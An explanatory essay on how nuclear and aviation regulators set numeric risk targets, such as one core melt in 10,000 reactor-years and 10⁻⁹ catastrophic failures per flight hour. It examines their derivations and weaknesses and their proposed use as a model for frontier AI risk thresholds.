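# Numeric risk targets in nuclear power, aviation and process safety, and their use as a model for frontier AI

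## What is a numeric risk target, and why compare AI with reactors and aircraft?

A numeric risk target is a stated number for how often a given harm may happen. Regulators and companies in nuclear power, aviation, chemical processing and railways use such numbers to decide how reliable a pump, a brake or a flight computer has to be. One of the best-known targets concerns the melting of a reactor's core, the part that holds the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted it for a two-year trial in 1983. Under this target, a reactor should "normally" suffer a major core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The target appears in the agency's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

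### Reading the number

Engineers write one in 10,000 as 10⁻⁴, which means one divided by ten four times. Lowering the exponent by one makes an event ten times rarer, so a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) event is a hundred times rarer than a 10⁻⁴ one.

The core-melt target of one in 10,000 reactor-years is a frequency, meaning an expected number of events per unit of exposure. For one reactor in one year, the expected number of melts almost equals the probability of a melt, but the two diverge as exposure grows. Suppose 300 reactors run for forty years, each exactly at the target. Together they complete 12,000 reactor-years, and the expected number of core melts is 1.2, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds one. If melts occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within the forty years is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 per cent.

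Targets also differ in their unit of exposure, and comparing them without converting the units is a common mistake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which says that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the nuclear limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about eleven times the aviation figure. This doesn't show that the nuclear rule is eleven times laxer, because the loss of an airliner usually kills the people aboard, whereas the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths.

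Core-melt frequency measures damage to reactors. Targets for deaths can limit either individual risk or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that one person in a given position, such as a resident at the plant fence, dies from the hazard. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. If the same plant stood beside a city instead of a village, the individual risk to the nearest resident would be the same, but the societal risk would be higher because more people would be in reach. One of the NRC's goals held that reactors should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of cancer death in the population around a plant. In 1985 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC, pointed out that this was an individual goal, though it sounds like a societal one, because the number of people affected made no difference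 to it.

Numeric targets also differ in how binding they are. Operators may not exceed a limit, while a goal is a level to aim for, which regulators consider without being bound by it. The advisory committee used both when it drafted trial criteria in 1980, giving each risk an upper "nonacceptance" limit and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was ten for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly a year's output from one large plant, and the goal was fewer than two. (The committee estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for the same output.) A plant with five expected deaths for that output would have missed the goal without exceeding the limit. The 1983 core-melt figure, which was qualified by "normally", was a goal. According to the NRC, the Commission kept it out of licensing decisions and hearings during the trial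 and left it out of the final 1986 policy, though the committee proposed it again the following year.

Engineers could nearly always make a plant safer by spending more, even after it meets its target, so meeting the target is not enough to decide when to stop. To judge whether an improvement is worth its price, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If someone will pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value is 10 million dollars. If 10,000 people each paid that sum, they would spend 10 million dollars in total and prevent one death on average.

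Many of the estimates come from wages. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes labour-market studies, most prominently by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, in which American workers who face a yearly accident risk of 1 in 100,000 earn about 61 dollars more on average. Dividing the extra pay by the risk gives 6.1 million dollars. The name is unfortunate because this figure values small reductions in risk, not a particular person's life, and it doesn't imply that the worker would accept certain death for 6.1 million dollars. Regulators can also propose a figure themselves. The advisory committee's 1980 draft would have required spending of up to 1 million dollars for each delayed cancer death averted and 5 million for each early death.

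### "How safe is safe enough?"

American nuclear law began without numeric risk targets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the phrase's meaning to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. In 1956 the commission told Congress that the probability of dangerous accidents had to come down to "an acceptable minimum". Nobody could yet calculate that probability for a power reactor, so engineers made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and designed barriers against them. Officials therefore accepted some unmeasured remaining risk with every licence, and did not directly address how much was acceptable.

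In 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed looking for the answer in accident statistics. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances between benefit and cost by trial, error and correction. People had lived for decades with cars, aircraft and power stations, and had bought, avoided or regulated them based on experience. On this view, the public had in effect agreed to the death rates that remained. The approach is known as revealed preference because it infers what people want from what they do. It assumes, as Starr acknowledged, that national accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide future decisions.

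Starr estimated a death rate and a yearly benefit per person, in dollars, for each of several activities and plotted one against the other. The points seemed to fall along two lines, one for voluntary activities such as skiing and one for risks imposed on the public. Starr inferred that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than imposed ones for the same benefit. Along each line, the accepted risk appeared to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would lead people to accept eight times the risk. Starr also suggested that people judge other dangers against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

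This pattern would appeal to a regulator because, if it held, an engineer could work out the benefit of a new technology, note that exposure to it was involuntary, and read the acceptable death rate off the graph. In 1981, at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, Starr suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, which is the level of routine risks that people normally accept, and a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. The NRC and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) both restate the design target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. But 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million, so one of the two numbers is wrong by a factor of ten.

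Otway and Cohen (1975) reran the analysis on Starr's own data in *Revealed Preferences*, a research memorandum from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, and their results did not support his graph. Part of the evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for work rather than danger. When they subtracted 2 dollars an hour for basic labour, the relation between risk and the remaining pay became roughly a straight line. For the wider set of activities, their best fit had voluntary risk rising with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth. Lines with such different slopes cross, so the gap between them cannot be a constant factor of a thousand or any other number. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio based on these data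 speculative.

Otway and Cohen's own exponents are no more trustworthy than Starr's, because their line for involuntary risks rested on only three points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. But their exercise does show how sensitive the answer is to the way benefit is measured. Starr valued electricity at about 1,000 dollars per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the utility sector's sales and got about 100 dollars. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand, as large as the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. They also noted that the original papers carried proper caveats, which later users often dropped.

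The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues objected that Starr's method treats the risks people put up with as the risks they find acceptable. People may put up with a danger because they do not know about it, cannot afford to avoid it, or have no say in the matter. Accident records look the same in all these cases, so better data would not have met the objection. In 1978 Fischhoff and his colleagues used a questionnaire to ask people how risky various activities were and how risky they ought to be. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reviews this and later surveys and reports that people consistently consider the current level of risk too high for most activities. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already found its optimum level of risk by trial and error.

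The surveys supported Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. They gave less support to his view that people accept more risk when they choose it freely. Familiarity, personal control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to affect what respondents would accept. Respondents tended to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known too, so some of the effect that Starr attributed to free choice may come from control and familiarity. Slovic and colleagues also found that experts and the public often judged different things when they rated risk. Experts' ratings followed the number of deaths in an average year. Lay respondents could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings also reflected factors such as the threat to future generations.

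Questionnaires also have a weakness, because respondents give up nothing by asking for less risk. Accident records at least reflect decisions that involved real trade-offs. Even so, the survey results are enough to show that living with a risk doesn't necessarily mean accepting it. Past death rates alone therefore can't yield a target, and someone has to choose the number. Khlaaf and West recount Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, so Starr seems to have agreed that others should make that choice.

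### Why researchers put the question to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Its developers decide whether to train or release a model largely by capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with published policies of this kind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies covered abilities such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous action. A capability threshold is not a limit on the likelihood of harm. If a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the danger also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get access to the model and how well society's defences would hold. A company that releases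 the model might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains such a weapon, or a much larger increase. When they wrote, Koessler and colleagues could find no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

Several researchers have therefore turned to industries that do state a numeric risk target. Koessler and colleagues draw on nuclear, aviation and maritime practice to propose risk thresholds for AI. For example, a system might be allowed to add no more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They recommend that companies use these thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, emphasizes that government agencies commonly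 define the acceptable level of risk for nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI relies mainly on developers governing themselves. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also criticize this reliance on self-governance but see less need for new numeric thresholds. They want AI models in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the thresholds that those fields already apply.

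## How did nuclear regulators arrive at one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years?

An advisory committee proposed the figure in 1980, partly because engineers doubted that they could demonstrate anything much lower. Nobody derived it from a calculation of how much harm the public would accept. The NRC left it out of the final 1986 policy but brought it back in 1990 as a benchmark. NRC staff settled only later how it related to deaths among people living near a plant.

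### From worst cases to frequencies

Some earlier proposals used a number a hundred times smaller, though for a different event. In 1973 the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They counted an accident as serious if it would give people outside the plant more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards kept the number but redefined a serious accident as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, according to the NRC's history of the goals. This loosened the standard, because the limit now applied only to worse accidents.

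Engineers had no systematic way to check a reactor against a numeric risk target until October 1975, when the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates but that its method was sound.

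### How engineers calculate the frequency of a melt

Probabilistic risk assessment, which many countries call probabilistic safety assessment, uses recorded failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people to estimate how often a rare accident will happen.

Analysts first list initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, that could start an accident. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Every path through the tree is one possible accident sequence. To find the chance that a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from that failure to the component faults and human errors that could cause it. They add the probabilities of faults when any one would be enough (a close approximation when all are small), and multiply them when several independent faults must occur together. For each path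 that ends in a damaged core, they then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probabilities along the path. They add the results for all such paths to get the core damage frequency.

A simplified example comes from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for the general public and revised in 1992. Suppose that the main pumps feeding water to the boilers fail once in 100 years of operation. The reactor could then overheat, so instruments should detect the failure and shut it down. If the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands, the frequency of both failures together is

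1/100 per year × 1/100,000 per demand = 1/10,000,000 per year.

HSE considered a chance of one in 10 million a year remote enough to need no further precautions, unless a single event could disable both the pumps and the shutdown system.

On another branch of the tree, the reactor does shut down, but its fuel still gives off heat that an emergency feedwater system has to carry away. HSE gives no failure rate for that system. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, the sequence has a frequency of one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times HSE's working ceiling for any single sequence that leads to a serious release. Adding a second emergency system of the same kind lowers the calculated frequency to one in 100 million a year, assuming the two fail independently. But if both draw on one electrical supply that fails once in 10,000 demands, the true frequency is about one in a million a year. Engineers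 call this a common-cause failure, and overlooking one can make the calculated frequency too low by a factor of a hundred, as here, or more. Assessors would therefore ask for two systems that work differently, perhaps one with electric pumps and one with steam turbines.

Human error is harder to put into the trees. Analysts have reasonable data on slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but little on operators who misunderstand the state of the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency core cooling. HSE had no measurement of how much such errors raise the frequency of large releases, but judged that good design could keep the increase below a factor of ten. It also warned against taking a total of one in a million literally. The number means roughly that the accident is a hundred times less likely than a person's death on the roads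 in a given year.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) describes three levels of assessment in its overview of an OECD survey. Level 1 ends with damage to the core. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material from the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Level 3 covers the effects on people and the environment, and fewer countries attempt it. Levels 2 and 3 each rely on the uncertain results of the level before.

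### Three Mile Island and the rival proposals

The accident at Three Mile Island made numerical goals a matter of policy. In May 1979, less than two months later, the advisory committee recommended that the NRC consider them. A presidential commission and the NRC's own Special Inquiry Group told the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. Both also urged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to an NRC policy statement in the Federal Register (1995).

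The committee delivered its trial goals in October 1980. Its goal for the core was one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. According to the NRC, the committee did not rely on a lower number because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it difficult to show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than that. The committee therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release, so that designers could not depend on prevention alone. It also gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths by raising the number of those deaths to the power of 1.2, so 100 early deaths in one accident counted as about 250.

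The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, also proposed one in 10,000 for serious core damage. It reasoned that, at that rate, a fleet of the expected size should have an accident like Three Mile Island only once in several decades. It wanted regulators to use risk assessments when writing general rules, but not to make them a licence condition for individual plants.

Starr wanted to rely more on the owners' self-interest. A core melt destroys an expensive asset, so protecting the investment might require more safety than protecting the public would. Starr still saw a role for the NRC in requiring measures that protect the neighbours but not the plant, such as containment and remote siting, and in checking that companies followed good engineering and management practice.

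At General Atomic, a reactor company, Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell proposed a line on a graph that paired each size of accident with an acceptable frequency. They too used one in 10,000 as a boundary, which they linked to the lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. But they offered two versions of the line for societal risk, one allowing 100 later cancer deaths at that frequency and the other 0.1. This thousandfold difference suggests that the analysis itself did little to determine the limit. The three groups also each had a different reason for using one in 10,000, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

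The NRC then held two workshops on the question in 1981. The first, in Palo Alto, California, in April, is described in the NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal*. The NRC invited people from "technical, social and humane disciplines". One panel discussed quantitative goals and another discussed qualitative ones. The qualitative panel's report in the proceedings includes a section on why the public was apprehensive. At the second workshop, in Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, in July, participants from industry, universities and public interest groups worked on a draft statement.

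### What each draft changed

In February 1982 the Commission, the panel that heads the NRC, published a proposal with two qualitative goals. The first was that no individual should bear a significant additional risk from nuclear accidents. The second was that the risk to society should be as low as reasonably achievable, and comparable to or below that of competing ways to generate electricity. A numerical guideline supporting these goals said that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby people's risk of accidental death or to their risk of cancer death. The Commission also included the figure of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, and proposed weighing safety spending at 1,000 dollars for each person-rem avoided (a person-rem is a radiation dose of one rem received by one person).

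The 1983 trial version was less strict in three respects. The Commission removed "as low as reasonably achievable" from the societal goal, and it confined the policy's cost-benefit test to plants that missed a numerical objective. The guideline on accidental death now referred to "an average individual" near the plant, which made it less strict about the risk to people whose homes were more exposed than most. The Commission left sabotage out because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

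During the trial, the staff compared a few earlier regulatory decisions with what the goals would have suggested and found them generally consistent. The NRC notes that this finding depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The comparison was not a demanding test, because it covered few cases and the staff had a lot of freedom in applying the goals.

In August 1986 the Commission kept the two health objectives and dropped the core-melt objective and the cost-benefit guideline. The staff had not wanted the policy to state the health objectives separately, but the advisory committee disagreed and the Commission included them. The Commission also reduced the radius for the cancer objective from 50 miles around the plant to 10. This made the objective harder to meet, because an average over 50 miles would have included many people whom a release would barely reach.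 The Commission also proposed for further study that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

### Deriving the two health objectives

Regulators turn each percentage into a yearly risk by multiplying it by the risk that people already bear. The NRC's figures imply that an American's yearly risk of death was about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and about 2 in 1,000 from cancer. The calculation is then short:

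- Early death, for an average person within one mile: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 in 10 million a year.
- Death from cancer, for an average person within ten miles: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 in a million a year.

If nobody lives within a mile of the site boundary, analysts assume that somebody does.

The Commission chose 0.1 per cent so that people living or working near a plant would have "no special concern" about being close to it. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. This reasoning supports a small fraction, but it would support 0.05 or 0.2 per cent equally well. The committee had been just as approximate in 1980, when it set its limits on individual risk well below the sum of all other risks and below the risks from the main competing source of electricity.

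The objective is a fraction of existing risk, so it also becomes laxer where people are already more likely to die. HSE put the average yearly chance of contracting a fatal cancer in Britain at one in 300. At that rate, 0.1 per cent would allow 3.3 cancer deaths per million people a year instead of 2, although British residents had not agreed to accept more risk from a reactor.

A more serious weakness is that the objectives count only deaths. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiation from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi did limited direct harm, but the accident contaminated a large area and forced residents out of their homes for years. A plant could meet both American objectives and still pose a substantial risk of such an accident. NRC staff had raised land contamination well before Fukushima, but in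 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because their models could not predict it well enough. In 2013 the Commission again declined to write such a goal and told the staff to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

### How core damage came to stand in for deaths

A Level 3 assessment is cumbersome for everyday decisions about valves and pumps, because it also has to model the weather, the surrounding population and the evacuation. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed a hierarchy of criteria, with the verbal goals at the top, followed by the health objectives, the large-release guideline and finally tests of the plant itself. One test brought back the core-melt figure of one in 10,000, "for all but a few existing plants". Another required that fewer than one melt in ten lead to a large release. In 1990 the Commission accepted one in 10,000 as "a very useful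 subsidiary benchmark" for rules on preventing accidents.

The large-release guideline was abandoned because the staff could not find a workable definition of a large release. In 1993 they reported that, at a frequency of one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The Commission allowed them to stop working on a definition.

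NRC staff found a replacement in the large early release frequency, which the Electric Power Research Institute had introduced in 1995. They defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release that happens before the effective evacuation of people nearby and could cause early health effects. In 1997 they proposed a guideline of one such release in 100,000 reactor-years. They estimated from existing risk assessments that this would be low enough to meet the objective for early deaths without being stricter than necessary.

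Dividing each health objective by the matching accident frequency gives the highest chance of death per accident that the substitution allows. For early deaths, 5 × 10⁻⁷ divided by 10⁻⁵ is 0.05, so the guideline is sufficient if a large early release would give the average person within a mile at most a 5 per cent chance of dying. For cancer, 2 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 10⁻⁴ is 0.02, so one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years is sufficient if a melt would give the average person within ten miles at most a 2 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. Whether these conditions hold depends on the containment, where people live and how quickly they can leave. The core-melt figure had been in circulation since 1980, so the health objectives can explain why regulators kept it but not where it came from.

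In 1996 the advisory committee recommended making core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal. NRC staff considered the proposal as part of a wider revision of the policy (NRC, 1998) and later drafted a version that included both plant measures. The Commission declined to issue it in 2001. The NRC confirms that the policy has not changed since 1986, so the official safety goals still do not include the figure of one in 10,000 reactor-years.

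### Goals beside a legal standard

An operator whose plant misses a safety goal has not broken the law. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the NRC's executive director, Travers (2001), told the commissioners that the policy "was not a regulation, but influenced various regulatory actions". The law requires "adequate protection", and the NRC presumes that a plant provides it by complying with the regulations. In 1990 the Commission described adequate protection as a case-by-case finding about a particular plant and site, and reserved the goals for more general use. The advisory committee thought the goals should be used to test whether the regulations are good enough, by checking whether the plants licensed under them meet the goals as a class.

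The difference matters most when the NRC wants to impose a new requirement on a plant it has already licensed. Zheng and colleagues describe the two tiers of the backfit rule, which governs such requirements. The rule took this form after the Union of Concerned Scientists brought a case that led to a 1987 court ruling. The NRC may not consider cost if a measure is necessary for adequate protection, and it used this tier after Fukushima to order operators to prepare strategies for extreme events. For a measure that goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would increase safety substantially and that the benefit justifies the cost, as it did when it ordered some plants to install hardened containment vents.

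NRC staff use the safety goals to screen proposed measures that go beyond adequate protection. Before doing a full cost-benefit analysis, they estimate how much a measure would reduce core damage frequency and whether the containment would probably hold. The figures also affect changes that operators request. Under the 1997 guidance, a plant with a core damage frequency above one in 10,000 reactor-years may keep operating, but the NRC expects any change the operator proposes to lower the risk or leave it the same.

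The Commission said in 1990 that it would not turn the goals into limits because the uncertainties in the results were still too large for the numbers to serve as licensing standards. It also noted that the plants it had sampled already did better than the health objectives required. A limit at that level would have changed little at those plants, but it would have given their owners a new reason to dispute the calculations.

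### Other countries' criteria

Regulators elsewhere have chosen targets up to a hundred times lower, and several have made them binding. The table gives a selection from the OECD survey that Gordon and colleagues summarize.

| Country | Core damage criterion, per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1 in 10,000 | Objective |
| China, South Korea | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants; 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Objective |
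| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants; 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Limit |
| Switzerland | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, both for existing plants | Limit and objective respectively |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | Objective for existing plants; limit for new ones |
| France | 1 in 100,000 for new plants | Limit |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million | Limit |
| India | 1 in a million | Limit |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden | None set by the regulator | – |

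Swedish operators must define and justify their own criteria, which range from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Britain has no core damage criterion in the survey and sets targets for radiation doses and deaths.

These figures can't be used to rank the countries by safety, because countries define them differently. The French limit covers technical failures, human error and natural hazards but excludes malicious acts, and France has a separate objective of one in a million that covers only events starting inside the plant. Definitions of a large release vary even more. Finland and Japan define it as a release of caesium-137 with a radioactivity of 100 terabecquerels, while Swedish operators use a share of the core's contents and Hungary describes the release in words. A regulator without a numeric target may still control risk strictly, by requiring several independent barriers or every reasonably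 practicable improvement.

Many countries ask for a tenfold improvement in new reactors, to one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years. American manufacturers adopted the same aim for their advanced designs. In 1990 the Commission applauded this commitment but declined to make it a requirement.

### Changing rules in the United States and Japan

Core damage frequency applies to reactors with solid fuel that can melt. It makes little sense for a design whose fuel is already liquid, so the NRC has been preparing licensing rules that do not depend on the type of reactor. Under guidance it endorsed in 2020, designers of advanced reactors add up the risk from all the accident sequences they analyse and compare the total directly with the health figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million.

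The proposed Part 53, a new chapter of the NRC's regulations, would require applicants to propose a comprehensive measure of risk, or a surrogate for one, and to demonstrate that their design complies. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls this a departure because such measures had previously informed decisions but had not been formally required. In 1990, the Commission had rejected using numerical objectives as licensing standards. By July 2026, according to Gordon and colleagues, the NRC had adopted a technology-neutral licensing approach that uses Level 3 measures.

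The NRC is also revising the rest of its rulebook. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, required the rewrite and set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules. It also directed the agency to reconsider its assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very low doses. If the NRC adopted a model that predicts fewer cancers at low doses, existing reactors would appear to meet the cancer objective by a wider margin without any change to their equipment.

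Japan's regulator lists one in 10,000 as an objective, but the country is still debating a formal policy on safety goals. Utilities already report core damage frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a million, so Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual international target would give them no reason to improve and might even revive the "safety myth", the belief before Fukushima that a plant was safe if it complied with the rules. They also warn that a strict target of one in a million might lead analysts to adjust their models, knowingly or not, until the plant passed.

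They propose binding health objectives as an upper limit on risk, plus a target for each plant that must be lower than its current risk estimate. Operators would revise the targets at safety reviews every ten years and commit to physical improvements. Plants that already meet the general standard would therefore have to keep improving. But operators would also have a motive to report a high initial estimate, because that would make later reductions easier. Someone would have to check the estimates independently, and Zheng and colleagues report that Japan's regulator mostly comments on utilities' assessments without rigorously verifying them.

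## How did aviation arrive at one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours?

Unlike the core-melt figure, the aviation figure came from a calculation. British regulators took the accident rate of the 1960s, estimated how much of it came from faults in aircraft systems, and divided that amount among an assumed hundred ways in which such faults could bring an aircraft down. The accident rate and the share due to system faults were rough estimates, and assuming a hundred made the analysis manageable.

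### Sharing out an accident rate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular numbered AC 25.1309-1B that guides manufacturers of airliners, traces the number to Concorde. It credits the work to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, although that body dates only from 1972 and a predecessor must have begun it. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to causes such as weather or pilot error. The rest is division:

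- Severe accidents from all causes: 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.
- Those due to aircraft systems: 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.
- Allowance for each of 100 catastrophic failure conditions: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of every cockpit display while flying in cloud. The Concorde standard required the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. During certification, the regulators found it onerous to analyse every hazard and add up the results. For the general British requirements that followed, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

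Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different rate, roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in 10 million, which regulators tightened to one in 10 million to improve safety. On this account the target demanded a fourfold improvement, whereas the FAA says it held new aircraft to the existing standard. The FAA dates the 10⁻⁷ figure to the 1960s, so statistics from the 1970s can hardly be its origin, though they may have helped to justify it later. Since the two accounts reach the same target from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, the derivation is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

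No data support the last line. The FAA itself calls the hundred conditions "theoretical", and equal shares are a convenience, since one condition at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and many far rarer ones could also total less than 10⁻⁷. The current rule applies to each condition separately and does not limit their total. If a modern aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the ceiling, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the original allowance. Restoring that allowance would mean lowering each ceiling to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA also accepts a calculated result up to three times the nominal figure, because failure data are imprecise. With that tolerance, the total could reach 9 × 10⁻⁷, nearly the whole accident rate from which the British regulators started. This is a worst case, since many real conditions are probably well below the ceiling.

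The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable service record. That record is evidence for the whole design method, of which the number is one part. The number has also spread to aircraft with no such record. Vincent reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities.

### Matching severity to probability

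The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effects and allows each class a different probability.

| Class | Typical effects | Probability term | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
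| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

From minor upwards, each step in severity makes the requirement a hundred times stricter. Moving a failure condition by one class therefore matters more than almost any refinement of the failure data, and the boundaries have been contentious. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the current circular, reports that Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused because European guidance and industry practice put a small number of deaths in the hazardous class. Its own draft had defined "a small number" as one, but it dropped the definition after Airbus, Boeing and others objected.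 Manufacturers had set different limits depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept that.

The average in the last column is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the operating life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Engineers usually calculate the probability of the condition on one flight of average length, then divide it by the flight's length in hours. For example, two independent flight-control channels might each fail once in 100,000 hours on average. If both are working at take-off, each has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during a five-hour flight, so the chance of losing both is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by five gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the limit for catastrophic failures.

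Averaging risk over a whole flight could understate a danger that exists for only a few minutes, such as a fault in an automatic landing system. For such dangers, the FAA has engineers calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the flight's length, so that hours of safe cruising do not lower the figure.

### Single failures and hidden failures

Besides meeting the probability target for catastrophic conditions, engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. This approach, called fail-safe design, predates the numeric targets. A part with a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour would still need a backup if its loss alone could destroy the aircraft. The FAA warned in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous edition of the circular, that a record of no failures "may be extensive,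 but it can never be enough". It makes an exception only where any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that the failure simply would not happen, and it does not let manufacturers argue this from probabilities.

"Single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two pumps share an electrical supply, the failure of both therefore counts as one failure, which is a stricter way to handle common causes than estimating how often the supply will fail. The FAA had reason to be strict, because its first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (1982), reported that the most common problem with manufacturers' calculations was their treatment of events that were not independent. The present rule leaves some hazards, such as bursting engine rotors, to other regulations, and the circular excludes sabotage from the external events that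 engineers must consider.

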